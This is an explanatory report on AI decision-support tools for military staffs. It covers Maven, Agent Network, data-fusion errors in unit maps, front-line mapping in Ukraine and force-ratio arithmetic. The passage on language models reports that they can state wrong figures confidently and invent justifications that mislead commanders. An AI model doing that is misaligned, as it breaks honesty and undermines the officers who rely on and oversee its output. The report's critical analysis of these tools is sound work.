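# AI decision support for military commanders: what machine-generated tactical summaries can and cannot tell a staff in planning and debriefing

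## The staff's work and the tools that now summarise it

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander. Much of their work summarises where the units are, how strong each side is, how long help will take to arrive and which plan looks best. Officers long compiled these summaries by hand, and much of the raw material is still in spreadsheets and slides. Armed forces now give part of this work to AI decision support systems, software that gathers military data and turns it into summaries, forecasts or options for decision-makers. One product is the tactical summary, a short machine-made account of a battlefield situation in figures, map graphics or prose. How useful a summary is to a staff officer depends on which step of the staff's work it serves and what kind of software made it.

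### From mission to debrief

The US Army plans in seven steps, which it calls the military decision-making process. Its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) covers each step and its products. Staffs stray from the sequence in practice, and the Army later issued a handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, to reverse poor planning trends seen in training exercises.

The sequence begins when the headquarters receives a mission. The staff collects maps and orders, and each section updates its running estimate, a current list of facts and assumptions about its own field. As a rule, the commander plans in no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to subordinate units. At this point the commander expects to hear how much time there is and what state the force is in. In the Army guide's worked example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, so it can manoeuvre for only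 another 24 hours. The staff should ask for 400,000 gallons more and draw a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel does not arrive. Software can now draft the fact, the conclusion and the recommendation, but an officer has to check separately whether the fuel figure is current, whether that much fuel will last 24 hours, and whether the line is in a sensible place.

The staff then carries out mission analysis, stating the problem, tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before proposing any plan. The commander expects a briefing on the enemy, the ground and the friendly force, usually over a map. The map may show a front line between the ground each side holds, inferred from reports of unit positions.

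The staff then develops courses of action, which are possible plans for carrying out the mission. It starts by comparing the two sides' strengths. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, points out that US doctrine has no formal method for this and leaves it largely to judgement. Some software calculates the comparison instead. It assigns each unit a combat value, a number representing its fighting strength relative to a reference unit. It then calculates a force ratio by dividing one side's total strength by the other's, over a stated area and time. The Army guide also has tables of minimum planning ratios and movement speeds. The speeds can be used to estimate how long reinforcements, fire support or supplies will take to reach a unit, which might be called support time (a working term, not a doctrinal one). The commander expects a sketch and a written statement for each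 course of action. The Marine Corps, whose planning process is similar, also wants the plans to differ from one another and to address all the tasks.

In the wargame, the staff works through each plan against the enemy's likely reactions. This is often a discussion around a map and need not involve a computer. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, it should yield better estimates, branches (prepared alternatives) and sequels (follow-on operations). A commander reading the results wants to know where the plan fails and which decisions will come up. The staff then compares the remaining plans, typically in a decision matrix that scores each against the same criteria.

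The staff condenses a great deal of work into one briefing for the commander's approval. *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018), an officer's account, describes the operations officer presenting the results while the rest of the staff hope the commander will agree and not ask for a new plan. The last step is the order, a base document with annexes. The officer advises putting vital tasks in the base order because tasks in the annexes may get lost. This advice applies to any summary, because a busy reader may never see what the top page leaves out.

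During execution, the commander looks for differences between the plan and events. In heavy combat, the Army's assessments concentrate on enemy units destroyed, ground gained or lost, objectives secured and the condition of friendly forces. The guide separates measures of performance (whether the unit did the task) from measures of effectiveness (whether the situation changed as intended). A display full of completed tasks can make an operation appear to be going well even when the situation has not changed as intended.

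Afterwards, the commander and the unit hold an after-action review, a structured debrief on what was planned, what happened, why, and what to change. They need an agreed account of events, ideally based on ground truth, meaning what was actually true rather than what people reported. A simulation records ground truth, but in war a staff seldom has it and must reconstruct events partly from the reports that misled it at the time.

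### Calculator, simulation, language model

A line in a tactical summary might read, "The enemy facing 2nd Battalion is 1.8 times as strong; the reserve can reach the battalion in 95 minutes; the battalion will probably hold for two hours, so the reserve need not move yet." Three kinds of software could have produced the parts of this line, although it reads as a single judgement.

A calculator applying fixed tables could have produced the first two figures. If the enemy's combat values add up to 5.4 and the battalion's to 3.0, the ratio is 1.8. If the reserve is 38 kilometres away and the table gives a speed of 24 kilometres an hour, the drive takes 95 minutes. The same inputs always give the same answer, so an officer who doubts the result can check the reports, the table and anything the formula omits, such as the time the reserve needs to get ready.

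Estimating the two hours requires a simulation, which starts from a set of units, applies rules for movement, detection and losses, and advances the clock step by step. It is often run many times with different random draws. "Two hours" might be the middle result of several hundred runs, in which case the battalion gave way sooner in about half of them. The rules must also cover enemy behaviour. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which analysts lack accurate models and directly observed data. The holding time depends on what the attackers choose to do, whereas the driving time depends mostly on physics.

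A language model, software that generates text on the pattern of the text it learned from, could have joined the clauses and supplied the ending. The important word is "so". The reserve can wait at most 25 minutes, which is two hours less 95 minutes, but "need not move yet" omits that limit. CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications. A language model can also write "1.8" or "95 minutes" without any calculation, and the finished sentence would look the same. Only a record of which program supplied which figure would show whether the figures were calculated.

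Developers increasingly combine all three in one interface. The Pentagon's main decision support system is taking on modelling and simulation as well as intelligence and data on where forces are, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). However, AI.mil, the Pentagon's AI site, lists simulation (a project named Ender's Foundry) and language models (GenAI.mil) as separate programmes.

### What counts as an AI decision support system

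The literature has no agreed definition of AI decision support. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study published in July, proposes defining it by six functions, all of which a system must perform.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and connects data of many kinds, in near real time | Sensor reports, unit positions, weather, orders, social media |
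| Generate | Produces information suited to a particular user's role | Shows a logistics planner which units will probably run short of ammunition |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer arranges a screen around one task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that put a decision into effect | Drafts a situation update, or sends a fire order once a human approves |
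| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base | Filters information by classification before passing it on |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Reads from and writes to the Army's artillery control system |

Tactical summaries fall mainly under "generate", though "automate" also covers routine reports. The definition is narrower than common usage. It excludes a stand-alone force-ratio calculator and a chatbot that an officer uses to tidy up a paragraph, though either can give a commander misleading information.

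The interface function removes a familiar source of error, since nobody has to retype a grid reference. It also lets a wrong entry pass from one system to the next without a person looking at it.

### Maven and the claim of 20 for 2,000

The best-known US example is Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the government. It grew out of a 2017 project to apply machine learning to drone video and now combines satellite images, intelligence reports, maps and other feeds. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting.

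Maven has since spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In a March memo, the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, a status that brings what the memo called "stable funding" (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands. It had already moved its situation reports from a manual process to a Maven application, and about 5,500 Marines had used the system in a single month over the summer (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older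 systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

Maven's reputation owes much to the claim that 20 people using it can do work that once took 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source of the figure and draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on observation of a development exercise in June 2023. The XVIII Airborne Corps was refining Maven through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow them down to lawful ones, rank them and assign them to firing units. The exercises begin with basic simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The comparison is between the corps's targeting cell, which has roughly 20 people, and the 2,000-person time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US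 history.

The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a war. It measures how much targeting a given number of people can do, not how often they get it right. The count of 20 also leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped develop the system. The claim could still be true, and a saving anywhere near that size would be remarkable, but it is weak evidence for trusting a machine's force ratio or its choice of plan.

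Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use "20 for 2,000" as a benchmark for what software might do elsewhere, in ammunition resupply and in the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes. The tools they describe for those tasks do not exist yet. They think the main obstacle is data, because much of what a planner needs is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, and the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

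Wartime strike counts do not settle how accurate Maven is. They do not show whether each target was what the staff believed it to be, or what part the software played when it was not. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. According to media reports, the targets of the first 24 hours included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. Iran said that 168 children died there.

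Other armed forces have their own systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments at the tactical and strategic levels. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. CSET's *Coalition Operations* reports that it reached full security approval in a year, whereas accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. Allied governments face domestic political backlash over contracts with American technology companies, and some are publicly seeking AI under national control.

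### Agent Network

Staffs also have general-purpose language models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for them, has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. The portal began with Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August. These chatbots respond to an officer's questions. The Pentagon's next step is software that searches for material by itself.

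In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, with Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contractors and the Pacific, Southern and European regional commands as partners. According to the launch announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials also expect the agents to recommend courses of action, with military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses. The software would then be used in the middle of the planning sequence, where staffs have traditionally reached a recommendation through argument. The office in charge has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office,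 and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts have called for it to share more information with the public.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model or similar system together with memory, tools and a loop that determines its next step. With the right tools, an agent could run the calculator, start the simulation and write up the result. Because it selects which sources to query, two summaries of the same situation might rest on different reports. An officer checking a summary would need the agent's record of its steps as well as the summary itself.

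The Department of War has promised rigorous testing and says that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously, but the announcement includes no accuracy figures. A staff would want validation, meaning a demonstration that a tool is accurate enough for a stated use, and "decision support" is too broad a use to validate. The promise that commanders will stay in charge of every decision depends on their having time and reason to question an option that arrives in seconds. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence or without looking for any, makes such questioning less likely. Supervising the agents may be harder still. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Defense One, 2026) cites a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme, who said that many Pentagon offices are already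 deploying agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

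## Checking where unit positions and front lines come from

The force ratios, arrival times and plans in a tactical summary all depend on a map of where the units are. Software maps the enemy's units by data fusion, which combines reports from many observers and sensors into one picture. *An information fusion demonstrator for tactical intelligence processing in network-based defense* (Ahlberg, Hörling and colleagues, 2007) describes how this worked, and where it failed, in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's Information Fusion Demonstrator 2003 (IFD03). The demonstrator tracked a simulated enemy battalion of about 60 vehicles that landed at a ferry harbour north-east of Stockholm and drove inland past drones, a roadside camera and Home Guard patrols. Because the operation was simulated, the researchers could compare the fused picture with ground truth. Software now recognises vehicles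 in images far better than it did then, but it must still determine whether two sightings are of the same tank.

### From a sighting to a symbol

A drone's camera can detect an enemy tank driving along a forest road only if the tank stays in view long enough and stands out from its background. If the trees prevent that, the tank doesn't appear on the screen. False detections also happen, and they put a symbol on empty ground. Missed vehicles can be a large part of a force. *Conflict-based Force Aggregation*, by Cantwell, Schubert and Walter, describes an earlier Swedish simulation in which two companies of 17 vehicles each met near a small town. Observers saw 14 of the blue vehicles and eight of the red ones, so more than half the red company was missing before any fusion began.

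The next step is to identify the object. A camera might identify it as a T-80, or only as a tank, a tracked vehicle or a vehicle. A ground sensor that picks up vibrations can identify it only as a "heavy tracked vehicle". A vague report ought to produce a vague symbol, and in IFD03 it often did. But in one case the software combined one specific but wrong report with several vague ones and produced a precisely labelled symbol for the wrong type of vehicle, with nothing about it that would make an officer suspicious.

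By now the tank may have caused a dozen reports, and the software has to merge the duplicates. Cantwell and colleagues score every pair of reports for conflict, from 0 (no objection to their being the same vehicle) to 1 (they cannot be). The score has three parts: vehicle type, direction of travel, and the speed a single vehicle would have needed to cause both reports. The parts combine as

C = 1 − (1 − c_type)(1 − c_speed)(1 − c_direction)

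so one impossibility is enough to keep two reports apart. The speed part stays at or below 0.01 up to 22 metres per second, then climbs to 1 at 25. Two sightings a kilometre and 50 seconds apart imply 20 metres per second and could easily be one tank. If they are 40 seconds apart, the speed is 25 and the software treats them as two. A clock that is ten seconds wrong can therefore add a tank to the map or remove one.

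The software then searches for the grouping of reports with the least conflict overall. Similar vehicles driving close together are hard to tell apart because one vehicle could have caused all their reports. In Cantwell and colleagues' test, the software attributed 204 reports of 14 blue vehicles to ten vehicles, and 152 reports of eight red vehicles to nine. An officer would have seen a roughly even fight of ten against nine, when the actual forces were 17 against 17. The proportion was about right because the software's undercount of blue happened to offset the observers' failure to find most of red.

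To group vehicles into platoons, the software compares them with templates of how the enemy organises its units. A tank platoon, for example, might be five tanks driving 50 to 200 metres apart. Ahlberg and colleagues examined several moments in the IFD03 scenario closely, and the platoon symbols were wrong in instructive ways:

- At the roadside camera, the software put nine of ten vehicles into three correct platoons. It then paired two leftover vehicle estimates, one of them resting on old observations, and displayed a further platoon that was false.
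- On another road, it divided 15 vehicles into five platoons, one too many.
- When a company of 15 vehicles left the road, they slowed down and bunched up. The software counted all 15 correctly but showed two platoons instead of five, because its maximum spacing suited road driving and it had no rule against overfilling a platoon.

In the last case the software counted the vehicles correctly but reported less than half the actual number of platoons. IFD03 let its operator switch between reports, vehicles, platoons and companies. An officer who did so would have seen 15 vehicles, too many for two platoons, and could have discounted the platoon symbols. An officer can't make this check on a display that shows only the top level. Ahlberg and colleagues did not evaluate the company symbols, which the software built from the platoons.

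Templates also depend on the enemy being organised as expected. *Capabilities-based force aggregation using random sets* says that the existing methods all relied on knowledge of doctrine, while opponents increasingly assemble task forces for particular jobs. Losses cause a similar difficulty, because in Cantwell and colleagues' simple scoring, three tanks matched to a template of four give a fit of 0.75 whether the fourth tank was destroyed, is hidden or was never there.

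Cantwell and colleagues found that having several groupings of roughly equal merit was "more or less the normal state of affairs". They accept that software should still choose one to display, since a user with time to study the alternatives would have little need for automation. That is a fair argument for showing one grouping first, but the user should still be able to see that another was nearly as good. IFD03 calculated scores for the alternatives but displayed only the most likely one. It could even show a specific type of unit based on a vehicle count that was too low.

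### The age of a report

Every symbol also shows a position at a particular time. If the last sighting of an enemy company is 20 minutes old and the company can move at 30 kilometres an hour, it could have travelled up to 30 × 20/60 = 10 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Halving the sighting's age to 10 minutes would halve the radius to 5 kilometres and cut the area to a quarter, about 79 square kilometres.

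The circle is an outer limit only if the company's top speed is 30 kilometres an hour. Any error in the original position adds to the radius. Terrain usually reduces the area considerably. IFD03's tracking software treated a vehicle as a fifth as likely to be in a field as on a road, a twenty-fifth as likely to be in forest, and never in water. The likely positions then form strips along the roads.

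The age of a sighting has to be measured from when someone saw the company, not from when the report reached headquarters. If the report spent 15 of the 20 minutes in transit and the display counts from its arrival, the sighting appears to be only five minutes old, and the display shows the company within 2.5 kilometres of its reported position instead of 10.

Software can try to predict where a unit has gone, but only for a short time. After a drone lost sight of the company that had left the road, IFD03's forecast stayed reasonable for about two minutes. A minute later it was unreliable, and it recovered only when ground sensors detected the front of the column. At the scenario's typical speed of 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers more than 8 kilometres in ten minutes, so vehicles sighted several minutes earlier had already left the area.

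IFD03 faded the colour of old sensor reports but not of the vehicles and platoons made from them, so a platoon could look current even if it included an outdated sighting. Ahlberg and colleagues recommend colour-coding age in every view. A merged symbol should probably show the age of its newest sighting and its oldest important one, because otherwise one new report of one vehicle can make the whole platoon look current.

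### Why a blank area may not be empty

An ordinary map shows a wood with no symbols in it the same way whether a drone has just searched it or nobody has looked at it all day. Suppose the staff thinks there is an even chance that an enemy platoon is in the wood. If a sensor that would find such a platoon 80 per cent of the time searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. If nobody searches, it remains 50 per cent.

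IFD03's tracker lowered its estimate of enemy presence only where a sensor had looked and found nothing. It could do this because sensors reported their coverage as well as their sightings. For overlapping sensors, it multiplied their chances of missing the target, so two sensors that each miss 20 per cent of the time would together miss 4 per cent. That figure is too low if the same trees block both. Lowering the estimate only in searched areas is still sound, but it requires a staff to know where its sensors have been looking, which many reports of enemy positions do not include.

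Gaps in reports from friendly units are harder to interpret. A company that has sent nothing for an hour may have nothing to report, may have a broken radio, or may be in serious trouble. The map will keep showing its last reported position as if it were current unless someone sets the display to mark overdue reports.

### How a line is drawn from points

A mapmaker or a program infers a front line by plotting the forward positions of each side, joining them, and deciding what to call the ground in between. *The Grey Zone*, by the Substack writer delwinstrategy, sets out the US doctrinal terms for parts of this. The forward line of own troops connects the most forward friendly positions at a given time, leaving out small long-range reconnaissance parties, and it may have gaps. A force controls an area when it keeps the enemy from using it. Enemy troops cannot move through controlled ground,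 though enemy guns can still hit it.

*Where are the Frontlines?* (2025) presents a method for team-based video games that uses a support vector machine, a program that finds the boundary best separating two sets of points. The program gives each place on the map a value, positive on one team's side and negative on the other's. The front runs where the value changes sign, and the share of places with positive values is the positive side's share of the map. A high-end laptop processor can calculate both in under two milliseconds.

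The method sometimes draws an extra front line behind one of the teams. The paper calls this line mathematically correct but misleading, and suggests clipping or fading it. A more basic problem with using such a method in war is that the game has the exact position of every tank, whereas a staff must rely on reports. The program also assigns nearly every place to one team or the other, including places where there is nobody.

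### Ukraine's mixed ground

The war in Ukraine shows that a single line on a map can badly misrepresent where troops are. Both armies have their own digital maps, but much of what the public sees comes from volunteers and research groups who work out where online videos were filmed, then check them against satellite images and statements from both sides. Kyiv Independent's *Where is Ukraine's front line?* (2025) describes how mapping the front became much harder during 2025. Drones made it dangerous to hold positions close to the front, and Ukraine was short of infantry, with some commanders reporting large areas that had none. Russian soldiers began to slip through in groups of one to three, often going past the first Ukrainian positions. Soldiers from both sides then held positions behind each other's lines, and a military source compared the fighting in the city of Toretsk to a mixed salad.

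The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research organisation, maps the war in Ukraine daily. *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (ISW, 2026) describes a "pointillist frontline" where neither side holds a continuous line. Any single line drawn on a map of that ground puts some of each army's soldiers on the wrong side.

Most maps deal with this by adding a grey zone, but mapmakers disagree about what belongs in it. WarMapper, in *Ukraine maps are back*, argues that greying everything between the two sides' secure positions exaggerated how much ground they were contesting. It now marks "forward operating areas" only as far as the furthest confirmed Russian advance, and treats the rest of Ukraine as Ukrainian by default. ISW (2026) has added a separate layer to distinguish infiltrations from verified advances and from control. delwinstrategy distinguishes grey zones from no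 man's land, where neither side is present. It would mark the disputed village of Ternuvate as grey, the fields to its south as Russian-controlled, and an abandoned strip nearby as no man's land.

WarMapper's default is reasonable for a public map but would be risky on a commander's map, because ground with no reports of the enemy would appear as friendly ground.

Both sides in Ukraine have filmed soldiers raising flags in places they did not firmly hold, so how a mapmaker treats this footage is a good test of its rules. Roman Pohorilyi, co-founder of the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState, told the Kyiv Independent that when such footage appears, the team first tries to find out whether the soldiers are still alive, have dug in and can get reinforcements. This takes time, and Ukrainian commanders say that DeepState's updates typically come two to three days after events. Meduza's *Gains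 in Kupyansk, crisis on other fronts* (2025) states that the data on its map are usually at least 48 hours old. These maps may suit a reader following the war, but a battalion would need much fresher information.

Official figures are not necessarily better. In August 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff claimed that Russia had gained 3,500 square kilometres since March. ISW estimated about 2,346, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin keeps faking military progress to sell false narrative of inevitable victory* (2025), so the official figure was about 50% higher.

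That same month, Russian groups got more than 15 kilometres through the Ukrainian lines near the city of Dobropillia. The infiltration had begun in earnest a couple of days before 11 August, when DeepState drew it on its map as two long red prongs. Ukraine's military dismissed the prongs as a few scouts and saboteurs and told the public not to trust outside maps. The Kyiv Independent reports that false reporting within the army had kept the truth from the high command. Elite units then moved quickly to the area. One battalion commander who fought there, speaking anonymously, judged that the response would have come later without the DeepState map. The army's picture was wrong because of what people chose to report, and no fusion software could have corrected it from the same reports. DeepState's own contacts in the units helped by providing a second source.

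Other organisations reuse these inferred lines. A January humanitarian map by REACH (2026) credits DeepState for its front line and carries a warning that its data may contain errors, but the line looks as exact as the roads around it. When two maps agree, a staff officer should check whether one was copied from the other.

### What to look for on the display

A good display shows an officer how much evidence supports a symbol. For a platoon, the label might read: "Probably tanks. Three of five vehicles seen. One drone, last sighting 17:25, 12 minutes ago. Could also be part of a mechanised platoon." The officer can then send another drone, or decide that it does not matter which it is. The label includes the source because ten reports from one drone can all repeat the same mistake. The display should also make clear what the confidence rating refers to, since a staff can be sure that a vehicle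 is there but unsure what it is.

Areas that nobody has searched recently need different shading from areas that a sensor searched without finding anything. A front line could be solid where positions on both sides are confirmed and broken where someone has inferred it. Where the two sides' units are intermingled, it would be better to leave the line out and show the positions.

Some public maps already show how recent or certain their information is. Meduza marks recent events with red dots and earlier ones with grey, and calls its line of contact approximate. After someone made an unauthorised change to its map one night in November 2025, ISW introduced notes showing whether the day's edits are under way or final. ISW (2025) says that staff removed the change before the next day's work began. A military display needs the same protection against unauthorised changes, along with a record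 of who moved a line and on what evidence.

### ODIN

Units also report on themselves, and the US Marine Corps has changed the form of those reports. U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) ordered all units to send their operational situation reports through ODIN, an application in Maven, from 7 July 2026. Units previously wrote these reports as documents, which headquarters compiled and passed on. According to Terrill's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026), Marines now enter structured data points instead of narrative text, and AI tools combine the entries into a continuously updated dashboard. The existing reporting rules remained in force at the changeover, and units still submit after-action reports separately.

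The change should save a good deal of work. Staff would not have to read 40 documents to find out how many vehicles are running, and figures would no longer pass through several headquarters that each retype or shorten them. If every entry has a time and a place, software can calculate its age and flag units that are late to report. Officials also expect units to share information better. These expectations are sensible, but the officials in Terrill's article give no measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

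An invented example shows what might go missing. A platoon writes: "Engines heard north of the bridge at 0410, probably tracked. Too foggy to see. May be the company 2nd Platoon reported at 0330. Nobody has been past the tree line since yesterday." A form with boxes for type, number, place and time would keep "tracked vehicles", the bridge and 0410. It would not record that nobody saw the vehicles, that they may already have been reported, or that the ground beyond the trees was unsearched. If the form requires a number, the platoon will have to guess, and the dashboard will add the guess to the total.

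A better form could have boxes for all of this, and a remarks box for anything its designers did not foresee. The Marine Corps' order does not list ODIN's fields and leaves the instructions to a later task order, so it is unclear from the order how much of this applies to ODIN. An officer using the dashboard can find out by tracing one entry back to the unit that made it. The officer can also check that a blank box and a zero mean different things, since a zero reports that no enemy was seen, while a blank may only mean that someone was too busy to fill it in.

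A tired officer writing a prose report can leave out the time or bury the one important sentence on page three. Structured entries make omissions easier to catch, but they will not stop a unit from claiming to hold a position it has lost, and a false claim would reach the dashboard sooner than one in a prose report did.

### Starting a simulation from the map

To simulate the next few hours, a staff needs a starting arrangement of units. In *Decision Support Systems*, which summarises studies for the German defence ministry, Tolk and Kunde (2010) say that the software should generate this arrangement automatically from the data in the command system. They also require that data be adequate and validated. Automatic loading copies any errors in the command system's data into the simulation.

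The company that IFD03 showed as two platoons had five, so a simulation that loads platoons from the map would start every run with only two. The range of outcomes from a thousand runs would reflect chance in the fighting but not the three missing platoons. More runs would make the average steadier but no more accurate. Position errors carry over in the same way. If the enemy company from the earlier example is really 10 kilometres closer than its 20-minute-old symbol, it will arrive 20 minutes before the simulated one.

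The staff can reduce the problem by running the simulation from several versions of the starting map, for example with two, four or five platoons, or with the company at different points along the roads it could have taken. If the same plan does well in all of them, the error in the map matters less. If the preferred plan changes, the staff knows which fact to send a patrol or a drone to check.

Research models often avoid the difficulty. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish battalion model that reuses the IFD03 scenario but takes the enemy's movements from the ground-truth logs, so its results do not include the effect of errors in the map.

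## Reading a force ratio

Once a map shows which units are where, software can calculate a force ratio from its symbols. It looks up each unit's combat value in a table, adjusts it for the unit's size and remaining strength, and adds up the values for each side. Schubert and colleagues published their whole table in November 2025 with the battalion model they built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), so anyone can redo the sum by hand.

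### Sixteen platoons against seven

In FOI's scenario, a Red battalion advances west across Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje. It has 13 platoons of infantry in BMP-3 armoured vehicles and three platoons of T-80 tanks. Blue has six platoons of infantry in American M2 Bradleys and one platoon of M1A1 tanks. Most of the table's values are for whole battalions, so the model shares them out:

platoon's combat value = table value ÷ (16 × size) × remaining strength

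The model assumes 16 platoons in a battalion. Size is 1 if the table value is for a battalion and 3 if it is for a brigade. Remaining strength starts at 1.0 and falls as the platoon takes losses, and at 0.3 the model removes the platoon from the fight. With everyone at full strength, the totals are:

Red: (13 × 0.65 + 3 × 1.28) ÷ 16 = 0.77

Blue: (6 × 1.00 + 1 × 1.19) ÷ 16 = 0.45

Red has 1.7 times Blue's combat value. Counting platoons instead would give 16 to 7, or 2.3 to 1. Nearly all the difference between the two ratios comes from one entry in the table, the 0.65 that makes a battalion of BMP-3 infantry worth about two-thirds of a battalion of Bradley infantry.

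The paper describes 1.0 as the value of a fully capable armoured battalion, but its table gives 1.00 to the Bradley infantry battalion and 1.19 to the M1A1 battalion. The slip does not affect the ratio, but it would matter if an officer relied on the text and added a new tank battalion to the table as 1.0.

The model finds ways for these seven platoons to stop Red, although Blue looks likely to lose at 1.7 to 1. The model divides the area into 14 boxes, and platoons fight only when they are in the same box. Red's platoons arrive one after another. The best placement the model found uses one infantry platoon to delay the leading Red platoons and keeps the other five together further back, where the decisive fight takes place.

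Blue can be much weaker overall and still be stronger in each fight if the enemy arrives in groups. If four BMP-3 platoons reach those five Bradley platoons first, Blue has 5 × 1.00 = 5.0 against 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, an advantage of 1.9 to 1. If Blue beats them and loses 15% of its strength, it meets the next four with 4.25 against 2.6, still 1.6 to 1. If all eight had arrived together, the two sides would have been about even.

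This depends on Red's platoons keeping to their routes and timetable however the battle is going. A real commander who had just lost four platoons would probably stop and gather the rest. Good placements are also rare. The program sorted its plans into 51 groups, and only two of them contained a plan that stopped Red. With six platoons, Blue could not stop Red at all.

### Changing the area, the moment and the values

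The first row below is FOI's own case. The others are invented variations that use FOI's values.

| What the staff counts | Red | Blue | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole forces at the start | 0.77 | 0.45 | 1.7 to 1 for Red |
| Four BMP-3 platoons against Blue's delaying platoon | 0.16 | 0.06 | 2.6 to 1 for Red |
| The same four against Blue's main group of five | 0.16 | 0.31 | 1.9 to 1 for Blue |
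| The main group after four more BMP-3 platoons arrive | 0.33 | 0.31 | About even |
| Both whole forces, with Blue at 80% strength | 0.77 | 0.36 | 2.1 to 1 for Red |
| Both whole forces, with Red's infantry in BMP-2s | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.5 to 1 for Red |

All six ratios are correct, and a display could label any of them "force ratio". A mistaken identification could cause a change like the one in the BMP-2 row, and a ground sensor that reports only "heavy tracked vehicle" cannot rule out that mistake.

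The ratio also depends on which table entry is used. FOI's table lists T-80 battalions with 31, 40 and 51 tanks, valued at 0.78, 1.00 and 1.28, roughly in proportion to their tanks. FOI uses the largest. Because the model divides every battalion by 16, a platoon from the largest battalion counts as 3.2 tanks and one from the smallest as 1.9, even though the actual platoons might be identical. Using the 31-tank entry would lower Red's advantage from 1.7 to 1.5. Similarly, a platoon from the table's armoured brigade is worth 0.11 and one from an M1A1 battalion 0.07, presumably because the brigade's value includes its artillery and other support.

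The meaning of a ratio also changes with the size of the area. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, worked this out for RAND, an American research organisation. Davis starts from the Lanchester square law, a simple model of aimed fire in which each side loses troops at a rate proportional to the number of enemy shooters. Davis then assumes that an attacker facing a prepared defence needs three to one to break even, meaning that both sides shrink at the same percentage rate. The comparison of loss rates becomes:

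attacker's percentage loss rate ÷ defender's percentage loss rate = 9 ÷ (force ratio)²

At 3 to 1 the result is 1, so the two forces are shrinking at the same rate. At 1.5 to 1 it is 4, so the attacking force is shrinking four times as fast as the defending one.

If an attacker with 15 units faces ten sectors with one defending unit in each, the overall ratio is 1.5 to 1. The attacker can put nine units into three sectors, at 3 to 1, and use the other six to keep the remaining defenders busy. It then breaks even in those three sectors with half the overall advantage that the 3 to 1 rule seems to require. Davis puts the typical break-even ratio at about 1.5 to 1 for a whole theatre of war, and at 0.8 or 0.9 to 1 in mobile fighting where the defender has no particular advantage. A defender who can move reserves quickly will cancel some of the attacker's local advantage.

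Davis chose the square law because it is easy to work with, so these figures follow from an assumption, not from measurements of real battles. The warning about area holds without the square law, because any attacker who can concentrate forces can make the overall ratio a poor guide to the main fight.

### What the number leaves out

FOI's model leaves terrain and weather out of its loss calculations. Its table has no entries for drone units or fixed-wing aircraft, and its formula does not include surprise, training, morale or ammunition. A rocket artillery battalion has a value of 4.5, more than four Bradley battalions combined, and keeps that value after it runs out of rockets unless someone lowers the unit's strength by hand.

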